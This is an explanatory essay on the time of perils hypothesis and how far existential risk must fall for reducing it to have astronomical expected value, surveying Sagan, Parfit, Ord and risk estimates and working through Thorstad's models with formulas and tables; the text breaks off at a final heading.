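# The time of perils hypothesis: how far existential risk must fall for reducing it to have astronomical value

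## What is the time of perils hypothesis, and where did it come from?

The time of perils hypothesis is the view that humanity faces a high risk of destroying itself now, but that the risk will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). The idea has since moved into moral philosophy, where it affects the case for reducing the risk today. People alive now might secure an enormously long future by getting humanity through a temporary danger, but there may be no such future if the danger is permanent.

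### Catastrophe, risk and expected value

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) names two kinds besides extinction: a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives more concrete examples. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level for good. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed and house.

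The definition requires permanence, so a disaster that killed most people alive would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Greaves also points out that it would not in itself be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species that was as intelligent and as capable of a good life.

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, usually stated per century. A risk of 20% means a one-in-five chance of such a catastrophe within a hundred years. Estimates differ so widely that people often compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A fall from 20% to 0.02% is three orders of magnitude.

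The last term, expected value, is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of a hundred lives saved. Even a very unlikely outcome can add a lot to an action's expected value if the stakes are large enough.

### Why extinction might be far worse than near-extinction

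In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between that war and the one that kills everyone was "very much greater".

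His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take up less than a second. Survivors of the first war could eventually continue that history, but the second war would leave no survivors.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the total sum of happiness, and nearly all possible happiness lies in the future. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. Extinction would also prevent most of what they value, because the highest achievements in these areas would probably come in later centuries.

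Ord dedicates his book to "the trillions to come" and writes of millions of future generations on Earth alone. A rough estimate of the number of lives at stake is much larger. Ten billion people in each century for Parfit's billion years would make 10^17 lives, or about a million for every person who has lived so far. Settlements around other stars would multiply that number.

On that estimate, an action that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion is worth a hundred million lives in expectation, assuming that humanity, if spared, survives the full billion years. Reasoning like this underlies the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical expected value. Many who accept the thesis rank such work far above relieving poverty or improving global health.

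Several objections to the argument do not depend on the level of risk. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction would be on "person-affecting" theories, which roughly judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, since people who never exist are not there to be worse off. Someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering may not regret an early end to humanity, and some writers would welcome one for the sake of other animals. The reviewer of *The Precipice* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that many people would be reluctant to give up the certain rescue of a hundred people for a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving humanity's future, however good that future might be.

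These are serious objections, but the dispute over the time of perils does not depend on them. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants his opponents' assumptions that extra happy lives are a gain and that we should maximise expected value, and he still finds problems with the astronomical value thesis.

### Sagan, Parfit and Ord

Sagan imagined a sequence of events that might take place on many planets. Life forms, intelligence evolves, and the intelligent creatures discover laws of nature that let them save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do with this power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

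Sagan thought the Earth had reached this stage. Physicists had built nuclear weapons in 1945, germ warfare had recently begun to use molecular biology, and he expected people to discover more dangers of their own making. He estimated that someone who landed on the Earth at a random moment in its past or future would have less than a one in ten million chance of arriving in these few centuries. They are also the first centuries in which any species can leave the planet, and Sagan hoped that self-sufficient communities on other worlds would protect humanity from a disaster on one of them. His account already includes the two routes to safety that later writers discuss, restraint and dispersal.

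The clearest statement of the idea comes a few pages later, in Sagan's reply to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III. Gott assumed that people today probably do not live at the very beginning or the very end of their species' history. From this and the age of the species, he inferred with 97.5% confidence that humans will last no more than 8 million years, and with the same confidence that they will last at least 12 years. Sagan answered that the present is unusual because new weapons make humanity's short-term prospects worse than Gott's method implies, while new spacecraft make its long-term prospects better if it survives the short term. He found the case for calling the present extraordinary in this way compelling, but he did not know how to predict whether the weapons would hasten extinction more than space travel would delay it.

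Parfit first expressed a similar view before *Pale Blue Dot* appeared. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, traces this view through Parfit's work. In 1984 Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On what matters* (2011), he wrote the well-known line "We live during the hinge of history." He added that if people act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and ...", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

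MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, and notes that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. The only argument MacAskill could find is in a 2015 talk, where Parfit said that the danger would ease once people had spread into space.

The hinge of history is easily confused with the time of perils, but either could be real without the other. MacAskill takes the hinge to be the time at which a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. The present might be that time because people are about to fix the values of every later civilisation, even if the risk of extinction were modest. The present might also be very dangerous but not especially influential, if nobody can do anything about the danger. MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that the present is the most influential time ever.

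Ord devoted a book to the idea. He calls the period the Precipice and dates it from the first atomic explosion, in 1945. Much like Sagan, he thinks humanity's power has grown very fast while its wisdom has hardly grown. He opens with the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine's captain could not tell whether war had started and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines sent to Cuba, the agreement of these two officers would have been enough to fire it, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

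In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord also argued that such a period can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity would not survive many centuries at this level of risk. If the risk is one in six per century, the probability of surviving ten centuries is about 16%. If it is one in a hundred, that probability is about 90%, so the period could last a very long time. But this shows only that a period of very high risk will probably be short. It could end because people reduce the risk and reach what Ord calls existential security, or because they die out, and we need some further reason to expect the first outcome.

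### How high do informed people put the risk?

Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. He attributed most of it to artificial intelligence (AI), at one in ten, and engineered pandemics, at one in thirty. He put nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the AI figure was the product of two guesses, a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. There is better evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because *Homo sapiens* has survived them for about 2,000 centuries, which suggests a risk below one in 2,000 per century.

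The large numbers have no such track record. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that, with so little hard evidence, a more sceptical method might put the risk at one in 1,000 rather than Ord's one in six. In a lecture four years later, *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord also revised his view of the separate dangers, judging that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

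*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an older figure, from an informal poll of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Their median best guess at the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The question did not cover collapse or dystopia, and the poll's organisers advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

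Recent estimates from people who work on these dangers are higher. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. "Disempowerment" is ambiguous here. Some respondents remarked that humans might permanently lose control without the future losing its value, and one put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The respondents had also chosen to spend their careers on the problem, many of them presumably because they already thought the risk was high.

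AI researchers in general are less worried. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares the estimates of AI systems with those of 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question had no deadline and excluded all other causes. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

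Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe much milder than extinction, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. On the assumption that AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe, from any cause, by 2100. Extinction would normally involve at least that many deaths, so these experts should think it less likely.

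This evidence shows that many informed people take a risk of about one in five seriously and that many others would put it much lower, but it doesn't measure the risk the way a mortality table measures the risk of dying at sixty. Thorstad calls the view that existential risk this century is very high "existential risk pessimism", and for concreteness he sets the risk at 20%.

### The puzzle

Existential risk pessimism seems to support the astronomical value thesis. People usually have more reason to guard against a probable disaster than an improbable one, so a higher risk should make reducing it more valuable.

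But the figure of a hundred million lives assumes that humanity, once spared, survives the whole billion years. If the risk is 20% in this century and stays at 20% in every later one, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about one chance in five billion of surviving a hundred. Preventing a catastrophe in this century would then mostly give humanity the chance to face the same odds in the next. MacAskill mentions in passing that if the risk of extinction stays high indefinitely, we lose the grounds for thinking that reducing it is enormously valuable.

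Thorstad develops this point with a series of simple mathematical models. Across a wide range of assumptions, higher risk either leaves the value of reducing it unchanged or lowers that value. The most promising way he finds to believe both that risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value is to suppose that the period of high risk will soon end.

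## Why can higher risk make reducing it less valuable?

Thorstad's argument starts from a simple model that Ord devised in an unpublished paper, *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). On this model, the value of reducing the risk is large but not overwhelming, and Ord asked what it would take for that value to become vast. Sittler (now Adamczewski) set out the model in more detail in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018). Thorstad then used it to argue against the astronomical value thesis in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which grew into *High risk, low reward*.

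### The Simple Model

Thorstad's Simple Model makes three assumptions. Every century of human life has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe. And every existential catastrophe causes human extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

Humanity gains the value of a century if it survives that century. The probability of surviving the first century is 1 - r, the probability of surviving the first two is (1 - r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the world is therefore

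v(1 - r) + v(1 - r)^2 + v(1 - r)^3 + ...

Each term is 1 - r times the one before it, so this is a geometric series with sum v(1 - r)/r. If the risk is 20%, the whole future is worth 4v, or four times the present century. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by the fraction f, from r to (1 - f)r, without affecting the risk in any later century. The probability of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gains v for this century and a future worth v(1 - r)/r, for a total of v/r. The cut is therefore worth fr times v/r, or fv, which does not depend on the level of risk r.

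For example, halving a risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the probability of survival. Survival is worth 5v, so the cut is worth 0.5v, or half a century. Halving a risk of 2% adds only one percentage point, but survival is now worth 50v, so the cut is again worth half a century. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Sittler quotes Ord's remark, about high and low risk, that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

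No action of this kind can therefore be worth more than v. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century to humanity's expected future, because the next generation would face the same risk as before. Ord still thought the work was important. Halving the risk would add an expected half-century of civilisation, which is a great benefit, but he thought it was proportionate to the difficulty of the task, which might require people to give up new technologies or live under much stronger surveillance.

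The earlier estimate valued lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion at a hundred million lives. On the Simple Model, with a risk of 20% and ten billion lives in each century, the same reduction is worth fifty lives.

### Fractions and percentage points

Thorstad points out that comparing cuts of the same number of percentage points, rather than the same fraction of the risk, weakens the pessimist's case. A pessimist might think this comparison fairer, because going from 20% to 10% looks much harder than going from 2% to 1%. If f now stands for the absolute reduction, from r to r - f, its value is fv/r. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, a hundred times as much.

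We can measure a reduction in risk in percentage points or as a fraction of the existing risk, and the choice matters only when we ask what a given effort can achieve. Ord expected each percentage point to become harder to remove as fewer remained, which is why he and Sittler worked with fractions. If a given budget always removes the same fraction of the risk, the level of risk doesn't affect the value of spending it. Higher risk would make spending more valuable if the budget removed a larger fraction of a high risk than of a low one, perhaps because nobody had yet tried the easy measures. That could well be true, but the value would still never exceed v.

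The Simple Model also uses a single number, r, for both the risk in this century and the risk in each later century. A higher risk this century makes a proportional cut more valuable because there is more risk to remove, but a higher risk in later centuries makes the cut less valuable because it shortens the future that would be saved. The two effects cancel because r is constant, and they would not cancel if the risk later fell.

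### Futures that grow more valuable

It is hard to believe that every century has the same value, since later centuries may contain more people, who live longer and better lives. Thorstad therefore considers futures in which the value of a century grows. If the first century is worth v, the tenth is worth 10v under linear growth, 100v under quadratic growth, and 1,000v under cubic growth.

Cutting this century's risk raises the probability of reaching each century by the same proportion. It therefore raises the value of the whole future by the fraction fr/(1 - r), however that value is spread over time. For linear growth, the future is worth v(1 - r)/r^2, so the cut is worth fv/r. The same method gives fv(2 - r)/r^2 for quadratic growth and fv(r^2 - 6r + 6)/r^3 for cubic growth. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

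| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes the reduction in risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when risk is low. The most valuable centuries come late, and humanity will probably not reach them if it faces a 20% risk in each century. If value grows cubically, the hundredth century is worth a million v. But at 20% risk, humanity has only about one chance in five billion of surviving that long, so the hundredth century adds 0.0002v to the expected value of the future.

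Thorstad concludes that growth does not reconcile a 20% risk with astronomical value. He sets no threshold for "astronomical", though, and 60.5v is substantial. At ten billion lives per century, it implies that removing even a millionth of this century's risk would be worth about six million lives, so the reduction could easily be highly cost-effective.

That figure depends on cubic growth starting now. The usual reason for expecting cubic growth is that humanity might settle space in every direction at a fixed speed, so the volume it occupies would grow with the cube of time. *High risk, low reward* gives several reasons for caution. Demographers expect the human population to shrink, only a society determined to expand would keep settling in all directions for many centuries, and the start might be a long way off. A delay matters a lot when the risk is high. If cubic growth began after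 twenty centuries of constant value, the figure would fall from 60.5v to about 0.8v.

### When the sum has no limit

If value grows exponentially, rising by the same percentage every century, the expected value of the future can be infinite. Suppose that each century is a times as valuable as the one before and that the risk of existential catastrophe is r per century. Each century then contributes a(1 - r) times as much expected value as the previous one. If this factor is below one, the contributions shrink and their sum is finite. Otherwise, the sum grows without limit.

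At 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.6v if value grows by 20% a century and about 3v if it grows by 24%. Once growth reaches 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year, the sum becomes infinite, and so does the value of reducing the risk.

This may look like an easy solution for the pessimist, since growth of 0.22% a year is very slow by recent standards. Sittler notes that the world's population more than tripled over the last century. Even at a risk of 50% per century, the population would only have to double each century to offset the risk.

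But the sum is infinite only if the growth never stops. Sittler argues that physics as we know it rules this out, and that cubic growth is the fastest a civilisation can sustain in the long run. In Thorstad's example, income per person that starts at $12,000 and grows by 2.1% a year would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. He also doubts that value would grow as fast as wealth, since someone with a million times as much money as another person does not have a million times as much well-being.

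These are good reasons to reject endless exponential growth, but weaker reasons to reject a period of very fast growth that eventually stops, and such a period might be all the pessimist needs.

### Immense value before an early end

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that reducing existential risk could still be enormously important even if a spacefaring civilisation were bound to destroy itself after 10,000 years. Such a civilisation might use advanced technology to produce an extraordinary amount of value each year, for example by creating large numbers of happy digital minds.

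A small change to the Simple Model tests this. Suppose that after two more centuries the value of a century jumps to a million v and stays there, while the risk remains at 20% per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 64,000v, compared with about 100,000v if the risk were a constant 0.2%. Higher risk still makes the cut less valuable, but only by about a third, because humanity has to survive just a few centuries to reach the more valuable ones.

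*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reaches a similar result with a smoother curve, in which value rises slowly, then very fast, and then levels off at a high cap. The report considers an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for one year. If both risk and value are constant, this is worth less than an hour of the world as it is today. If value follows the curve instead, it is worth about 36 years, even though risk stays constant.

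So reducing risk can have astronomical value even if risk stays constant and high, as long as value grows fast enough and soon enough. Thorstad's tables do not rule this out, because the curves in them rise too slowly in the first few centuries. The disagreement is about whether such a leap in value is likely. Bentham's Bulldog offers no estimate, but argues that we should at least give it some "non-trivial credence". That may be enough, because if the leap in the example had only one chance in a thousand of happening, the cut in risk would still be worth about 64v. One commenter on the post replied that in ordinary life expected payoffs usually shrink as the promised rewards get larger, and saw no reason why astronomical rewards should be different.

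Even if the argument succeeds, reducing the risk may not be the best option. If most of the value comes after the leap and humanity may not last long, bringing the leap forward could be better. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that someone who expects humanity to end early might place more value on speeding up space development.

### Cutting the risk in every century

The action considered so far affects only this century, but the effects of some actions might last longer. Sittler reports several of Ord's examples: lessons from nuclear arms control might help with later weapons, early research on existential risk might help people set priorities, and stable institutions might deal with new dangers as they arise.

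Lasting for a few centuries does not help much. On the Simple Model, removing all risk from the next N centuries is worth N times v. Thorstad therefore considers an action that cuts the risk by the fraction f in this century and in every later one. The world is then worth v(1 - r')/r', where r' is the new risk, (1 - f)r. Subtracting the original value leaves a gain of

(f/(1 - f)) × (v/r).

If the risk is 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five ninths of v, because the risk is still 18% and humanity still does not last long. Permanently halving the risk is worth 5v, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths, to 2%, is worth 45v.

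The gain grows without limit as f approaches one, and removing all risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do this. The gain depends on how much risk remains. Harris, who wrote a plain-language summary of Thorstad's paper, notes that lowering risk to a particular low level is worth roughly the same whatever the starting level, so a pessimist has to achieve a larger reduction for the same gain.

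It is also hard to believe that anything people do now will lower the risk by a fixed fraction for millions of years. Muñoz Morán suggests that the effects of most actions are unlikely to last more than fifty years, because political and technological changes weaken them and someone else would often have done much the same thing a few years later. Muñoz Morán offers this as a hypothesis, without supporting data, but the claim that an effect is permanent would need much stronger evidence.

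### Is constant risk believable?

Many of these results depend on the assumption that risk never changes. Under that assumption, even a risk of one in a million per century would leave humanity only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for a billion years. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, whose argument Sittler discusses, thinks it overconfident to give long survival such a low probability. Because we know so little about the distant future, he would put the chance at 1% or more.

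Sittler replies that neither number is obviously the modest one. Surviving for a billion years means surviving ten million centuries in a row, and assigning that a tiny probability seems less presumptuous. He thinks which number is more modest depends on what causes the risk.

Perhaps most existential risk comes from a few causes, such as wars between major powers and pandemics. If so, it is implausible that risk would stay constantly high. Humanity would probably die out within a thousand centuries unless it dealt with those causes, so surviving that long would be strong evidence that it had. The risk in the following century, given survival until then, should therefore be much lower than today's.

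Sittler takes the alternative picture from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or have mixed effects, but a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. If the urn never runs out, surviving earlier draws does not make the next one safe, and the risk might stay roughly constant for as long as people keep inventing things. It could even rise, for instance if people discovered weapons against which no defence was possible.

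Constant risk is therefore a substantial claim about technology, and anyone who uses the Simple Model to show that reducing the risk has modest value has to defend it. But the claim that risk will fall needs a defence too, and the evidence from survival does not provide one in advance. If humanity survives a thousand centuries, people living then can conclude that the risk was probably lower than they had feared, but this does not show that humanity is likely to survive that long.

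### Catastrophes with survivors

The Simple Model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, although the term also covers permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia. Thorstad says in a footnote that separating these outcomes may have interesting consequences, but that it won't strengthen the case for reducing the risk. He doesn't work this out, but a simple extension of the model supports his claim.

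Suppose that a catastrophe in any century leaves its survivors with a future whose total value is K. If the risk is constant, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, so avoiding one this century only delays K. K therefore counts equally whether or not the catastrophe happens now, and it cancels from the comparison. The gain from avoiding a catastrophe now is still v/r, and cutting the risk by the fraction f is still worth fv, even if K is negative, as it might be in a dystopia.

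The result holds only if K is finite and does not depend on when the catastrophe happens. People might also be able to improve K or the centuries before the catastrophe. Sittler distinguishes the probability that humanity survives from how many beings will live and how good their lives will be. If future lives were bad on average, perhaps because powerful people allowed vast numbers of powerless beings to suffer, preventing extinction would do more harm than good.

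*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes Bostrom's view that people who care equally about all times should devote themselves to reducing existential risk. The paper argues that this exclusive focus would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. If many futures lie in between, people can also affect the long term by making a surviving civilisation better. None of the formulas above measures the value of such improvements, so a low value for reducing existential risk does not imply that other ways of affecting the distant future have low value.

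### Risk as a discount rate

Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones. The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit's weight falls for each period that passes before it arrives. The Simple Model similarly multiplies the value of each century by 1 - r for every century that humanity must survive, so a constant risk of 20% works like a discount rate of 20% per century.

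This is discounting for uncertainty, which differs from pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject pure time preference, since it is hard to see why someone's happiness should matter less because of when they were born. But some critics of longtermism (roughly, the view that effects on the distant future matter most in our most important decisions) have appealed to it or to something close to it. *High risk, low reward* suggests that they may not need to. If the risk is high and stays high, people who care equally about every generation should still give little weight to the distant future, because it will probably never arrive.

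An existential risk of 20% per century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.22% a year, while economists commonly discount the harms of climate change by several per cent a year. The lower rate makes little difference over a decade, but it matters for the astronomical value thesis, which depends on benefits thousands or millions of years away.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how extinction risk affects people's patience. In each period of their model, everyone faces a risk m of dying individually, and humanity faces a risk M of extinction. A completely selfish person treats the two risks alike, since either event would end their life, and multiplies future benefits by (1 - M)(1 - m) for each period of delay.

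If people care about their descendants and births exactly replace deaths, somebody in the family will be alive to enjoy a future benefit even if the person who saved for it is not. Individual mortality then drops out of the discount factor, leaving 1 - M. Extinction risk still matters because extinction would kill the descendants too.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to think extinction is more likely will become more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it. The risk might then rise further and make them more impatient still. In the model, people respond to the risk they believe in, whatever the true risk. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, which is that people may support a measure if they are convinced it will lower the risk, because they can then expect a longer future.

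That exception is very broad, since anyone who pays to reduce the risk presumably expects the measure to work. The model also has no equation for how much people would choose to spend on prevention, so the paradox is an inference from their impatience. The effect may also be small. Growiec and Prettner report that economic models typically use discount rates of around 5% a year, and believing that the risk is 20% per century would add only about 0.2 percentage points to that. They also observe that governments now act as if the risk were close to zero. If so, impatience caused by fear of extinction can hardly explain why governments spend so little.

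The effect does matter for work that reduces risk only in later centuries. On the Simple Model, cutting the risk by the fraction f in a century that begins k centuries from now is worth fv(1 - r)^k, because humanity has to survive until then to benefit. A cut three centuries from now is worth about half of fv if the risk is 20% per century, and more than 99% if the risk is 0.2%. High risk therefore favours measures that work soon over institutions and research that would mainly protect later centuries.

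## How far and how soon must the risk fall?

The Simple Model assumes that the risk is the same in every century. Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk later falls, so humanity could face a 20% risk this century and still have a long expected future if it survives the next few centuries.

### A model with two levels of risk

In Thorstad's model in *High risk, low reward*, humanity faces a perilous risk r in each of N centuries, starting with this one. If it survives them all, it faces a lower post-peril risk, r_l, in every later century, forever. As before, each century is worth v and nothing of value follows a catastrophe.

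Let V_SAFE be the value of the future for people who have just come through the perilous period. They live in a Simple Model world with risk r_l, so

V_SAFE = v(1 - r_l)/r_l.

This is close to v/r_l when the risk is low. A post-peril risk of 1% makes the future worth 99v, and a risk of 0.01% makes it worth 9,999v. Humanity has a probability of (1 - r)^N of getting that far, so the value of the whole future, seen from today, is

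[1 - (1 - r)^N] × v(1 - r)/r + (1 - r)^N × V_SAFE.

This is a weighted average of two Simple Model futures, one where risk stays at the perilous level forever and one where it stays at the post-peril level. The weights are the probabilities of failing to get through the perilous period and of getting through it.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by the fraction f. The probability of surviving the century rises from 1 - r to 1 - r + fr, an increase by the fraction fr/(1 - r). The probability of reaching each later century rises by the same fraction, so we can multiply the value of the whole future by fr/(1 - r) to find what the cut is worth:

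fv[1 - (1 - r)^N] + fr(1 - r)^(N-1) × V_SAFE.

The first term is the value the cut adds during the perilous period. It equals the Simple Model's fv multiplied by the probability that humanity would not survive the period, so it cannot exceed fv. Thorstad calls the second term the "crucial factor". In that term, fr is the probability that the cut prevents a catastrophe this century, (1 - r)^(N-1) is the probability of then surviving the other perilous centuries, and V_SAFE is the value of what comes after them.

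For example, suppose the risk is 20% per century, the perilous period lasts two centuries, and this century's risk is cut by a tenth. The cut adds two percentage points to the probability of surviving this century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next one, so the cut adds 1.6 percentage points to its chance of reaching safety. The cut is therefore worth 0.016 × V_SAFE, plus 0.036v from the first term.

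Thorstad calculates the value of this cut for several lengths of the perilous period and several levels of post-peril risk.

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The paper's text attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but its table and the formula both give 0.01%.)

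If the perilous period is short, each tenfold fall in post-peril risk makes the cut about ten times as valuable. Each extra perilous century reduces the crucial factor by a fifth, because humanity must survive one more 20% risk. Lengthening the period from two centuries to five therefore only halves the value of the cut. With fifty perilous centuries, humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of reaching safety, so the crucial factor would shrink to almost nothing and the cut would be worth 0.1v, as on the Simple Model.

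Thorstad illustrates this with two cases. If you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long and happy life is likely if you survive, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving. If you face the same daily risk for a whole year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so you would do better to enjoy the time you have left. Surviving that year is far less likely than surviving even fifty perilous centuries, but the reasoning is the same.

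Writers who believe in a time of perils usually expect it to last a few centuries, so the left-hand columns are the relevant ones for them. In those columns, most of the variation comes from the post-peril risk.

### How large a fall does a given target require?

We can also turn the formula round, by choosing how much the cut should be worth and asking how low the post-peril risk must be. Suppose the target is M centuries, or Mv. When M is large, we can ignore the first term and replace V_SAFE with v/r_l, which gives

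r_l ≈ fr(1 - r)^(N-1)/M.

If the risk is 20%, the cut is a tenth and the perilous period lasts two centuries, this is 0.016/M. The table gives the required post-peril risk per century for three targets, with the fall from 20% in brackets.

| Target | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100v | 1.6 in 10,000 (3.1 orders of magnitude) | 2.7 in 100,000 (3.9) | 3.6 in a billion (7.7) |
| 1,000v | 1.6 in 100,000 (4.1) | 2.7 in a million (4.9) | 3.6 in 10 billion (8.7) |
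| 1 million v | 1.6 in 100 million (7.1) | 2.7 in a billion (7.9) | 3.6 in 10 trillion (11.7) |

Every ten extra centuries of peril multiply the required fall in risk by about ten. There is also a minimum fall, regardless of how long the peril lasts or how high the risk is now. The ratio of r to the required r_l equals M/f divided by a probability, so it is at least M/f. For a cut of a tenth to be worth a thousand centuries, the risk must therefore fall at least ten-thousandfold, even if the perilous period lasts only this century.

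"Astronomical" has no agreed threshold, so how far the risk must fall depends on the target value chosen. If the perilous period lasts between two and ten centuries, the risk must fall by three or four orders of magnitude for a target of 100v, and by seven or eight for a target of a million v.

A modest target may be enough for practical purposes. If each century contains ten billion lives, the 16v in Thorstad's table implies that removing a millionth of this century's risk is worth 1.6 million lives. That could be an excellent use of money, depending on the cost. But it is far smaller than the estimates that made reducing existential risk seem overwhelmingly important, which assumed that humanity would survive for a billion years.

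The highest target, a million v, may be impossible to reach if every century has the same value. Even with no risk after the time of perils, a future of a billion years (ten million centuries) would make the cut worth about 160,000v. For the cut to be worth a million v, humanity would have to last more than six billion years, or later centuries would have to be worth more than this one.

### Growth after the perilous period

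If later centuries are worth more, the risk does not have to fall nearly as far. Suppose that value starts to grow when the perilous period ends, so that under cubic growth the tenth century of safety is worth 1,000v. The Simple Model's formula for cubic growth then gives

V_SAFE = v(1 - r_l)(r_l^2 - 6r_l + 6)/r_l^4,

or about 6v/r_l^4 when the risk is low. The fourth power arises because a lower risk lets humanity reach more centuries, and the extra centuries are also the most valuable ones. Halving the post-peril risk makes the future about sixteen times as valuable, whereas without growth it would only double the value.

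If the post-peril risk is 0.3%, V_SAFE is about 74 billion v, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.2 billion v. The next table gives the post-peril risk per century needed to reach each target when the perilous period lasts two centuries.

| Growth after the peril | 1,000v | 1 million v | 1 billion v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016% | 0.0000016% | 0.0000000016% |
| Linear | 0.4% | 0.013% | 0.0004% |
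| Quadratic | 3.1% | 0.32% | 0.032% |
| Cubic | 9.4% | 1.7% | 0.31% |

With cubic growth, the risk only has to fall by about half for the cut to be worth a thousand centuries, and by a little over one order of magnitude for it to be worth a million centuries.

These figures conflict with Thorstad's conclusion that once the post-peril risk approaches "even a modest 1%", it is very hard to see how further changes to the model could give the cut a very high value. His conclusion holds if value stays constant or grows linearly. But with a perilous period of two centuries and a post-peril risk of 1%, the cut is worth about 32,000v under quadratic growth and 9.4 million v under cubic growth. The claim that the risk must fall by many orders of magnitude therefore depends on rejecting fast growth as well as on the survival probabilities.

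A long perilous period is harder to offset. Harris's summary of the paper describes the hypothesis as a perilous period of less than 50 centuries, followed by a risk below 1% per century, with each century more valuable than the last. At those limits, the cut is worth only 0.8v under quadratic growth and about 210v under cubic growth, so meeting them does not by itself guarantee a very high value.

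### What cubic growth assumes

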